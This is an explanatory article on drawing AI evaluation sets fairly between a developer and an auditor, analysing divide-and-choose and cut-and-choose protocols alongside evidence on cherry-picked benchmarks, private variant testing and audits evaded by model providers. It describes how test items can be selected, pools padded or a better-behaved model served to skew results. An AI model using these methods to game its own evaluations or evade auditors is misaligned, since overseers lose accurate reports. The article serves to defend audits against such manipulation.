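# Divide-and-choose and cut-and-choose protocols for drawing AI evaluation sets fairly between a developer and an auditor

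## What are the developer and the auditor trying to settle, and what are the two protocols?

When an outside auditor tests a developer's AI model, the two may disagree about which questions should go into the test. Divide-and-choose and cut-and-choose are candidates for settling this dispute. Both let people who distrust each other reach a result without a referee. In divide-and-choose, one party splits something into shares and the other picks one. In cut-and-choose, a method from cryptography, one party prepares many objects, the other opens some to check that they are sound, and the two then use the unopened ones.

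### The two parties and the test

The *developer* is the company that built the model, and the *auditor* is the outside party that tests it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of what an organisation does and claims, meant to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. The paper argues that AI companies have a structural conflict of interest because they compete on capability and speed while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. A developer in that position wants its model to score well in the audit.

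An honest auditor wants an accurate score, while a hostile one wants a low score, perhaps because it works for a competitor or has made its name by finding failures. The developer and the public often cannot tell which kind of auditor they have, so a rule for choosing test questions has to hold up against a hostile auditor as well as against the developer. Some auditors may instead favour the developer because they hope for its next contract. Neither protocol helps with these auditors, because both rely on the two sides having opposed interests. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

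An *item* is one test question or task, which the model passes (1) or fails (0). The *pool* is the full set of items available, and the *evaluation set* is the smaller set that actually counts. Write xᵢ for the result on item i and N for the number of items in the pool. The *pool score* is then

P = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N,

the share of the pool that the model would pass. The reported score is the same average over the evaluation set alone. The developer would like the reported score to lie as far above P as possible and a hostile auditor as far below it, while an honest auditor wants the two numbers to agree.

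"Pass" here means the outcome the developer would like to show. On a test of dangerous abilities such as hacking, the developer may prefer the model to look weak, in which case a failed attack counts as a pass. Treating xᵢ as a fixed number is a simplification, since a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to be consistent over eight runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

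### Why not use the whole pool?

Money is one reason. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 single-task runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost roughly $320,000. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks, has a policy of spending at most $10,000 on a run, but the result it published in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost $26,000.

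How much a test can be shortened depends on its type. Researchers have cut MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. They have so far cut agent benchmarks, where each item is a long task with its own random variation, only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of the models.

Test items also need to stay secret. ARC Prize holds that the test taker must not know what the test will be, but testing a commercial model means sending the items to its developer's servers. The foundation requires developers not to retain the data, but concedes that some leakage is possible over time. As another defence, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Limiting exposure is also one reason it doesn't test every model submitted. Each use of a private item adds to the risk of exposure, so an auditor who uses the whole pool on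 one model has few secure items left for the next.

So somebody has to decide which items count. Items differ in difficulty, and the choice of items can change how models rank, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Selecting items and shaping the test

A party can steer the result in two ways. *Selection* means getting favourable items from the pool into the evaluation set without changing the pool or the model. *Shaping* means changing the pool or the model. For example, a benchmark's owner can pad the pool with easy items or leave out hard ones, and a developer can train the model on the pool or serve a better-behaved version during the test.

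Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give an example of shaping from outside model testing. Meta runs a searchable library of the ads on its platforms. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation that they cite, the company tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what came up. The regulators could still have seen a cleaned-up sample even if they had picked their search terms by a fair procedure. Godinot and colleagues also calculate that a small audit can be shaped by changing very few answers. If an audit compares how often a model approves people from two groups, using 200 queries from each, changing two answers is enough to shrink the gap by one percentage point.

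Divide-and-choose addresses only unfair selection from a set of items, not omissions from that set. Every method of drawing a sample has the same limit, even a perfectly random one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) note in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that a sample drawn with their own protocol can reveal the quality of the items a data holder has registered, but not whether the holder left something out.

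### Divide-and-choose

Two people want to share a cake. One cuts it in two, the other takes whichever piece she prefers, and the cutter gets what remains. The cutter can protect himself by making two pieces that he values equally, so that he doesn't mind which one she leaves. The right to pick is all the protection she needs. The idea is at least as old as Genesis, in which Abraham divides the land into an eastern and a western part and lets Lot choose.

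Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, Polish mathematicians who worked in Lwów, began the mathematical study of the problem. Steinhaus presented it to the Econometric Society in 1947 and published a short paper the next year. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* gives his starting standard, which is that if n people share a cake, each must get at least 1/n of it. Each person judges the shares by their own taste, so the shares can add up to more than one whole cake. If one person likes only chocolate and the other only vanilla, a cake that is half of each can give both everything they want. Divide-and-choose meets the standard for two people, and the 1948 paper added a method for three. Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates* describes how one person cuts three pieces that she values equally and the others say which they would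 accept. If both reject the same piece, she keeps it and they share the rest by divide-and-choose.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses divide-and-choose for seabed mining. A company or state that applies for a mining site must propose an area large enough for two operations of equal estimated value. The seabed authority then chooses one half to reserve for its own use or for developing countries, and the applicant mines the other. The applicant must also submit its survey data for both halves, so the authority can compare them before choosing.

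For an AI test, the *divider* would split the pool into *parts* of equal size and the *chooser* would pick one of them as the evaluation set. Either the developer or the auditor can take either role. In a finer version, the divider makes many small *groups* of items and the chooser picks exactly one item from each to form the evaluation set. As with the seabed, much depends on what each side knows. A side is *informed* if it can predict, item by item, whether the model will pass. A developer that has seen the pool can become informed by running the model on it, and so can an auditor with enough access to the model.

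### Cut-and-choose

Some writers also call the cake rule "cut and choose", but the cryptographic method of that name has a different purpose. Crépeau's entry *Cut-and-choose protocol* (2005), in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, defines it as a two-party procedure in which one party tries to convince the other that some data was honestly constructed by an agreed method. Crépeau traces the first instance to Michael Rabin, who used it in 1977 to convince a party that a number it had received was the product of two primes of a particular form.

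Digital cash gives a simpler example. A customer wants her bank to sign a digital banknote for $10 without seeing its serial number, so that the bank cannot later trace how she spent it. The bank worries that a note it cannot read might be for $10,000. The customer prepares 100 notes, each with its own serial number, and seals them all. The bank picks 99 for her to open. If all 99 are for $10, the bank signs the last note unopened. A customer who includes one false note succeeds only if the bank happens to leave that note sealed, which is a one in a hundred chance. Crépeau notes that some small chance of undetected cheating nearly always remains.

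The cake rule concerns the total value of a piece, while cut-and-choose concerns whether each object is sound. Applied to an AI test, divide-and-choose concerns how many items in a part the model would pass, while cut-and-choose could show whether the items have correct answer keys and measure what their author claims. A set can favour the developer even if every item is flawless, or be well balanced but full of broken questions. Someone choosing cake also follows her own taste, whereas the bank in cut-and-choose has no preference among sealed notes and only needs to choose unpredictably.

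### Where the cake comparison breaks down

When two people share a cake, the cutter gets the piece that the chooser leaves, so a greedy cut is a bad idea. In an AI test, only the part the chooser picks counts, and the other parts are worth nothing to either side except for use in later tests. Unequal parts can still hurt the divider, because the chooser can pick the part that is worst for the divider, and that part alone determines the result.

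The parties' preferences also differ from those in cake-cutting. Two people sharing a cake both want more of it, and if one prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, each can get more than half by their own valuation. A developer and a hostile auditor can't both gain this way because their game is zero-sum. An item that the model passes raises the score, which helps the developer exactly as much as it hurts the auditor. An honest auditor doesn't fit the cake model either, since it has no preference for passes or failures and just wants the part that most resembles the pool.

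The usual guarantee in fair division is that neither person would prefer the other's piece. This guarantee has no direct meaning when there is only one piece. Any useful guarantee for an AI test must limit how far one side can push the score away from the pool score, whatever the other side does.

### Related protocols

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published protocol that applies divide-and-choose to AI evaluation sets, so the analysis has to draw on fair division, cryptography, sampling theory and research on audits. Several similar protocols exist, and they differ mainly in who makes the selection.

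In some auditing schemes, the auditor alone picks the queries. Godinot and colleagues have the two sides agree on a large set of candidate queries. The model's provider answers all of them, and the auditor then retrieves the answers to a smaller set without the provider learning which ones. In Ajarra and Basu (2026), *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor selects queries from a pool one at a time, based on earlier answers. Both papers allow for a dishonest model owner but assume that the auditor acts in good faith, which a developer facing a hostile auditor cannot assume.

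In other designs, neither side chooses the items. Karamuk and colleagues require the owner of a private benchmark to publish a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. A *randomness beacon*, a public service with scheduled releases of random values that nobody can predict or change, then determines which items the owner must disclose for inspection. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) derives a reusable public test set from a value such as a lottery result, after the parties have fixed the model and the scoring rules. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) is closer to cut-and-choose, since an auditor opens sampled items of a private benchmark to judge the quality of the rest.

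### A worked pool

If the model would pass 637 of the 1,000 items in a pool, the pool score is 63.7%. The divider splits the pool into ten parts of 100 and the chooser picks one, so only 100 items need to be run instead of 1,000. Splitting the pool into 100 groups of ten, instead of ten parts, would also give an evaluation set of 100 items.

A part of 100 items can't contain 63.7 passes, so the most even split has seven parts with 64 passes and three with 63. Whichever part the chooser takes, the reported score is within one percentage point of the true score. An *uneven split* puts items the model passes in some parts and items it fails in others. In the most extreme case, six parts contain only passes, one contains 37 passes and 63 failures, and three contain only failures. The reported score can then be 100%, 37% or 0%, even though the pool and the model haven't changed. To build such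 a split on purpose, the divider has to know beforehand which 637 items the model will pass.

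## How far can the choice of test items move a model's score?

### The error of an honest draw

A sample of items usually gives a slightly wrong score even when nobody cheats. Suppose an auditor draws n items at random from a pool of N, never taking the same item twice. The average over many such draws equals the pool score P, but a single draw will usually miss it. The *standard error* measures the typical size of the miss:

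SE = √[ P(1 − P)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The first fraction is the usual formula for sampling from an infinite pool of items. The second corrects for the pool being finite. It shrinks as the sample takes up more of the pool and reaches zero when n = N, because a sample containing every item has no sampling error.

For 100 items from the worked pool of 1,000, with P = 0.637, the formula gives √(0.637 × 0.363/100 × 900/999) = 0.0456, or about 4.6 percentage points (4.8 without the correction). Roughly two draws in three give a score within 4.6 points of 63.7%, and 95 in 100 give a score between about 55% and 73%.

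Free choice can move the score far more, since an informed side can push it to 100% or 0%. Such a result would look suspicious, so a careful cheat would choose a smaller shift. If the developer picks 70 items the model passes and 30 it fails, the score is 6.3 points above the pool score, but an honest draw would also yield 70 or more passes about one time in ten. Nobody could tell the two apart from the score alone, especially since the pool score is unknown and is what the test is meant to estimate.

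The developer can also gain without knowing any results in advance if it can repeat the draw in private. If it draws ten random samples, runs the model on each and reports the highest score, the expected reported score is about 7 points above the pool score.

Errors of a few points matter because the gaps between models are often smaller. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested shortened versions of BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and found that ten items could not reliably rank two models unless the models' scores on the full test differed by almost 15 points. Long tests also cannot reliably rank models whose scores are close. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 of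 the pairs, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better.

### Choosing the datasets

Most research on selective choice concerns whole datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, demonstrated the problem with a method its authors knew to be worthless, deleting the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method fails across the full archive, but it beat the baseline on all twenty datasets that the authors had picked for the purpose. The paper also cites published work that reported results on 22 of the archive's datasets, or on 48 of 85, without explaining the choice. Its authors could not determine whether those researchers had picked favourable datasets or had some harmless reason.

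The choice of tasks also changes how language models rank. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models using their results on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, then a standard test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three places.

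In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many models could be made to look best by deliberately choosing the datasets. They ranked thirteen models, from classical statistics to deep learning, by forecasting error on different-sized subsets of a varied set of benchmarks. With four datasets, 46% of the models (six of the thirteen) could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, as is common in the field, the shares rose to 54% and 92%. Doubling the number of datasets from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%, but 77% of the models could still reach the top three with six.

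These figures measure what a determined person could do with all the results in hand, not how often researchers do it. They are also in ranks, and a model can gain several ranks from a tiny difference in score. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites an experiment that measured the effect in points. Two families of language models were almost tied on BBH and on MuSR, another reasoning benchmark. The experimenters sorted fresh questions by two features that predicted which family would do better, and this produced gaps of six to eleven points in either direction. So a party can move a comparison substantially with only a rough idea of what kind of question suits which model.

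### What developers report

Developers choose which benchmarks to mention when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025, and 63.2% of them appeared in only one company's releases. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reviewed 23 releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual test. An outsider can't tell whether a company never ran an unreported benchmark or ran it and left out the result. Neither finding proves that anyone hid a bad result, since a specialised benchmark may suit a specialised product.

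Selection can also happen inside a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses the term "silent subsetting" for running part of a benchmark and reporting the result as if it covered the whole.

When a developer discloses how many test items it left out, readers can calculate how much the omission could have changed the score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, for which a model must write a working fix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% but leaves out 23 problems whose solutions did not reliably pass on the company's own systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score on the full 500 would have been about 71.5%, and if it had passed them all, about 76%. The omission could therefore have inflated the score by at most 3.4 points, which is less than GPT-5's reported 5.8-point lead over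 OpenAI's earlier model o3. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, such omissions were fairly common. Epoch, a research group that runs its own tests, left out 16 problems for technical reasons, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to the full 500 in later releases.

When the item set is fixed, the scores developers report can closely match independent measurements. Epoch AI also compared published scores with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using one model per company. For Grok 4, the developer reported 87.5% and Epoch measured 87%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 69.8% and 67%, a difference of one standard error. The comparison covers only one benchmark and doesn't cover results that developers chose not to publish. Still, it suggests that developers' opportunity to choose test items is a larger worry than misreporting.

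### Keeping the best of many attempts

A developer can also test many versions of a model, without choosing the items, and publish only the best score. As with the ten private draws, the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high.

The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies privately tested several unreleased variants and published only the ones they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site leading up to its Llama 4 release.

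To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine rivals in between. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objects that the researchers' simulation, which showed much larger gains, used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The objection to the simulation is fair, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at roughly 100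 points for ten variants in one place and roughly 50 for twenty in another. The overlapping margins are a poor defence, though, because a company that enters twice and keeps the higher score is exploiting noise.

LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually remove the effect of luck on its initial score. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several variants before release, and it marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A one-off audit collects no new data afterward, so a lucky score would go uncorrected.

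The effect of hidden attempts also depends on how similar they are. Variants of one model tend to fail the same items, so they provide fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants require the same extra margin as 5 to 19 unrelated attempts, depending on how correlated the variants' scores are. One third-place model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a statistically supported lead, but it would lose that support if its developer had secretly tried three or more variants. Outsiders know neither the number of variants nor their similarity, so they can only say how much hidden testing could have taken place without invalidating a claim.

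### Choosing the items a model fails

An auditor or critic could pick the hardest items to make a model look bad. A search in December 2026 found no documented case of an auditor doing this on purpose. Benchmark builders do something similar when they drop questions that current models already answer, but their aim is to keep the test from becoming too easy to distinguish between models.

Removing the test items that certain models solve penalises those models. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, for keeping only items that five chosen models had all failed. They argue that this gives any new model an artificial advantage over those five. In their more extreme illustration, two models each solve half of all tasks but score 100% and 0% on a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second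 fails.

Li explains why even a softer filter works against the models that take part. Suppose a benchmark keeps an item only if fewer than half of a panel of four models pass it. Model A's result then matters only when exactly one of the other three passes. Such an item stays if A fails it and is removed if A passes it, so A's result can remove its own successes but never its own failures. Li found that the penalty persisted on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when the panel's models answered in a different prompt format. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets against one model at a time and found that the resulting sets could also be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. Under the strongest filters, most models scored between 35% and 45% on two language-inference tests, a range so narrow that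 a handful of items could reorder the ranking.

Hard items are also more likely to be broken. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI checked 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found many tests that rejected correct solutions. A hostile auditor who selects items that a model fails will collect broken ones without looking for them, and can then present the low score as the result of a demanding test.

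### Why checking the finished sample is not enough

A sample chosen by one party can match the pool in every respect a checker looks at and still give biased results, so checking that the sample resembles the pool is not a sufficient defence. Suppose the pool in the worked example covers ten topics of 100 items each, and the model passes at least ten items in every topic. A developer who knows which items the model passes can pick ten passes per topic, producing a sample that matches the pool's mix of topics and a score of 100%.

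Research on fairness audits, which check whether a decision system treats groups of people equally, supports this concern. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) found that an audited party can choose a sample that makes an unfair system look fair and is very hard to distinguish from an honest sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) found that such misleading samples can pass statistical checks of representativeness. It advises auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample freely, and to demand larger samples.

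A large sample gives limited protection if the developer can still choose the items. In the worked pool, the developer could submit 637 items, well over half of the total, and report 100%. With 800 items, the highest possible score is still about 80%. A larger sample mainly helps by making unnatural selection easier to spot, which requires something to compare the sample with.

Rules that apply before anyone sees a result are stronger. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) proposes an automatic way to shorten benchmarks. It warns that somebody could adjust the method's settings afterwards to favour a particular model, and recommends fixing and publishing the settings before the evaluation. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, go further and treat the whole procedure as the benchmark, including how organisers collect, seal and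 score the questions.

Someone checking a finished sample has to guess which kinds of bias to look for and can't see how many other samples the party that drew it tried and discarded. An auditor who controls the draw doesn't need to know either. If neither side can influence which 100 items are drawn or repeat the draw, the standard error is 4.6 points, no matter how well the developer can predict its model's answers. A publicly verifiable draw meets these conditions by taking the choice away from both sides, whereas divide-and-choose gives each side part of it.

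## What does divide-and-choose guarantee when both sides can predict the scores?

Suppose the developer and the auditor both know which 637 of the 1,000 items the model will pass, and each knows that the other knows. The developer splits the pool into ten parts of 100, and a hostile auditor picks the part used for the score. If both play optimally, the reported score is 63%, compared with 63.7% for the whole pool.

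### Guarantees from fair division

Fair division has two main standards. *Proportionality* is Steinhaus's requirement that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. When two people share a cake, divide-and-choose lets each of them guarantee themselves a share that meets both standards.

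Goods that can't be cut may put both standards out of reach. If two people have to share a single diamond, one of them will envy the other. Budish (2008), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, a draft of an article on assigning course places to students that appeared in 2011, proposes a weaker standard for such cases. A person's *maximin share* is the most they could guarantee themselves as divider if adversaries chose first and left them the worst bundle. If uᵢ(A) is the value that person i puts on bundle A, then

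maximin share of i = max over all splits (A₁, …, Aₙ) of min { uᵢ(A₁), …, uᵢ(Aₙ) }.

In Budish's example, two students share four objects and can take at most two each. One student values the big diamond at 70, the small diamond at 25, the pretty rock at 3 and the ugly rock at 2. Her safest split puts the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock. The worse bundle is worth 28, which is her maximin share, although a proportional share would be 50. If the other student could choose first and took both diamonds, she would be left with rocks worth 5.

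Proportionality and envy-freeness don't apply when only one part counts, but the maximin share still applies almost unchanged. The developer values a part by its number of passes, and a hostile auditor picks the part with the fewest, so the developer can secure the highest minimum that any split allows. The auditor is guaranteed a ceiling on the score, because it can pick the lowest-scoring part of any split. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2019) calls the general versions of the divider's and chooser's guarantees Maxmin and minMax. In the AI test, the developer's floor and the auditor's ceiling are the same number.

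### The equal split

Let S be the number of items in the pool that the model passes, K the number of parts and m the number of items in each part. The parts contain S/K passes on average. The lowest part can't have more than the average, and it contains a whole number of passes, so

passes in the lowest part ≤ ⌊S/K⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. By picking the lowest part, the auditor can always hold the score to this level. The developer can always reach it by making the parts as equal as possible, so that each has either ⌊S/K⌋ passes or one more. Since S/K equals m times the pool score P, the reported score is

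⌊mP⌋ / m,

which is below P by less than 1/m, or less than one item in the part.

In the worked pool, S/K is 63.7, so the developer makes the most even split and the auditor picks one of the three parts with 63 passes. If the developer tried for a higher score by putting 70 passes into each of nine parts, only seven would remain for the tenth, and the auditor would pick that part and report 7%.

The loss of 0.7 points is small compared with the standard error of 4.6 points for a random draw of 100 items. Only about one random draw in six would land within 0.7 points of the pool score, and a draw would need about 825 items to reduce its standard error to 0.7 points. But the error from divide-and-choose is always in the same direction, while the errors of random draws cancel out over many audits.

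This precision depends on both sides already knowing all 1,000 results. They learn nothing new from the test, but a regulator or customer who doesn't know the results and has no reason to trust either side can learn from it. An outsider who sees 63 passes in the chosen part and assumes that both sides played well can conclude that the model would pass between 630 and 639 items in the pool. An outsider who trusts only that the auditor picked the lowest-scoring part still knows that the pool score is at least 63%.

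### Swapping the roles

If the auditor splits the pool and the developer picks, the developer takes the part with the most passes. That part's score can't fall below the average, so the auditor also does best with an equal split. The score is then the average rounded up, ⌈mP⌉ / m, which is 64% in the worked pool.

The gap between the two results depends on the size of the parts:

| Split of the 1,000 items | Developer divides | Auditor divides | Standard error of a random draw of the same size |
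|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parts of 20 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 10.6 points |
| 20 parts of 50 | 62.0% | 64.0% | 6.6 points |
| 10 parts of 100 | 63.0% | 64.0% | 4.6 points |
| 5 parts of 200 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 3.0 points |
| 2 parts of 500 | 63.6% | 63.8% | 1.5 points |

One item can still decide the result near a threshold. If a regulator required 63.5%, the model's pool score would be high enough, but with parts of 100 items the model would fail when the developer divides and pass when the auditor does. Assigning the roles by coin toss would bring the average score to within half an item of the pool score, but the score in any single audit would still be rounded up or down.

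### Scores between 0 and 1

Many tests give partial credit. An equal split is still possible if every item's score lies between 0 and 1. The divider sorts the items from highest to lowest score, then puts one of the top K items in each of the K parts, does the same with the next K, and so on for m rounds.

Any two parts dealt this way have totals that differ by at most 1. To see why, take two parts A and B, and let aᵣ and bᵣ be the scores of the items they receive in round r. The difference between their totals can be written as

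(a₁ + … + aₘ) − (b₁ + … + bₘ) = a₁ + (a₂ − b₁) + (a₃ − b₂) + … + (aₘ − bₘ₋₁) − bₘ.

Each bracket is an item's score minus the score of an item from the round before. Later rounds never contain higher scores, so no bracket is above zero. The whole difference is therefore at most a₁ − bₘ, which is at most 1. Swapping A and B gives the same limit in the other direction.

The lowest part is therefore less than one point of credit below the average, as with pass/fail items. The proof also shows that part A, without its best item, never has a higher total than part B. A standard from Budish has the same form. It allows one person to envy another only if removing one object from the other's bundle would end the envy.

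The proof holds for any order within a round, so the developer can choose an order that improves the balance. With two parts and scores of 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, dealing in the same order each round gives totals of 1.5 and 0.7. Reversing the order in the second round gives 1.1 and 1.1. Finding the best possible split of a large pool can be computationally hard, but the developer can stay within the limit without finding it.

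### Why the divider has no advantage

In ordinary fair division, a divider who knows the other person's tastes can get more than half. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) gives an example in which Alice likes every part of a cake equally and Bob likes some parts more than others. If she didn't know his tastes, she would cut two pieces of equal size and get half. Because she knows them, she can make two cuts so that Bob values both pieces equally but one is worth 5/8 of the cake to her. A tiny adjustment then makes him take the other.

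Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022) describe the general method in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*. The divider ranks the goods by his value for them relative to the chooser's. He then puts just enough of the lowest-ranked goods in one pile for the chooser to prefer it, and keeps the rest. Vincent Crawford analysed the divider's advantage in a 1977 article, *A Game of Fair Division*, and in an essay with the same title in *Essays in Economic Theory* (1983). A divider who knows the chooser's preferences should make the chooser, rather than himself, indifferent between the bundles. The result is still envy-free, but the chooser envies the divider's role, as Nicolò and Yu (2006) put it in *Strategic Divide and Choose*.

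The method works only if the two people value the goods in different proportions. An AI test with a hostile auditor is zero-sum, so the developer has nothing to give up that it values little and the auditor values highly. The same is true of two people with identical tastes in cake, since any value that one gains the other loses. Crawford found that the divider's advantage disappears when tastes are identical and is small when they are nearly identical. In the AI test, the chooser has a slight advantage because rounding always goes the chooser's way.

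The divider's advantage returns if the auditor is honest and picks the part whose score is closest to the pool's. The developer could then make six parts with 100 passes each and spread the other 37 passes over four parts, nine or ten in each. A perfect part is 36.3 points from the pool score and the others are about 54 points away, so the auditor would pick a perfect part and report 100%. An informed auditor can prevent this by announcing beforehand that it will always pick the lowest-scoring part. That policy lowers the developer's result by less than one item if the passes are split equally.

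Uncertainty about preferences changes who benefits in ordinary fair division. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) discusses a method for dissolving business partnerships in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. When each partner's valuation is private, the chooser has the better role. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that uncertainty favours the chooser when there are few goods and the divider when there are many. In an audit with a hostile auditor, each side knows what the other wants, but one of them may not know which items the model will pass.

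### What the result assumes

The result requires the score to be an average of separate item scores. A safety audit that fails a model for a single catastrophic answer doesn't meet this requirement, and its outcome can depend on who divides. Suppose one of the 1,000 items produces such an answer. If the developer divides, the auditor picks the part containing that item and the model fails. If the auditor divides, the developer picks one of the nine other parts and the model passes. To be sure of catching the problem when dividing, the auditor would need at least ten such items, one for each part.

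The parts must also be equal in size, so that a pass adds the same amount to the score in each. If the pool had 1,003 items, three would have to be removed before the split, and a party that could choose them might pick three that the model passes or three that it fails. The model must stay the same too, because predictions about one version are of little use if the developer serves another during the test.

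### Run-to-run randomness

Because a model's results vary between runs, let pᵢ be the probability that it passes item i. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a divider who knows them can deal the items out in the same way, and the expected numbers of passes in any two parts will differ by at most one. The actual number in the chosen part will still vary. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the score over R runs of each item is

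√[ w / (mR) ],

where w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the items in the part. An item that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to w, while one that it passes half the time adds the most.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Qwen-Plus had an overall score of 63.6%, close to the worked pool's, and a w of 0.0566. At that w, the score from a single run of a 100-item part has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, over three times the rounding loss. Averaging five runs reduces it to 1.1 points. Reducing it to 0.7 would take twelve runs, or 1,200 item runs, more than running the entire pool once.

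Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation *prediction noise* and the variation from the choice of questions *data noise*. An equal split removes nearly all the data noise but none of the prediction noise. For a model like Qwen-Plus, this would reduce the typical error on 100 items from about 4.6 points to 2.4. The benefit may be smaller when an audit compares two models on the same items, because Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in such comparisons.

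Developers can't fully remove the randomness by changing the model's settings. Zhou and colleagues used a low *temperature*, which makes a model's word choices less random, and expect more variation at higher temperatures. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word. It also notes that most companies selling access to models either don't let customers fix the random seed or don't keep results reproducible when their systems change.

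Even an equal split can produce a lucky or unlucky score. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) studies the same problem for goods of uncertain value, such as a sports player who may get injured after joining a team. A division can be fair in expectation and still leave someone envious once the outcomes are known. The developer and auditor should fix the number of runs beforehand, so that neither can stop or continue depending on the results.

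### Can an auditor predict individual items?

Predicting a model's overall score is much easier than predicting which items it will pass. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how well various AI systems would do on benchmarks and to rate how hard each question was for a typical system. On four of five large benchmarks (the exception tested fact recall), its estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, but its ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

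An auditor may be able to guess that a model will score around 64% without having much idea which of the ten parts is the worst. To find out reliably, the auditor would have to run the model on the whole pool, which a smaller evaluation set is meant to avoid.

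## What goes wrong when only one side can predict the scores?

In the worked pool, an equal split protects both sides only because each can predict every item. If only the developer can predict the scores, it can pack the passes into some of the parts and hope the auditor picks one of those. If only the auditor can predict them, it can pick the worst of ten parts that differ only by chance.

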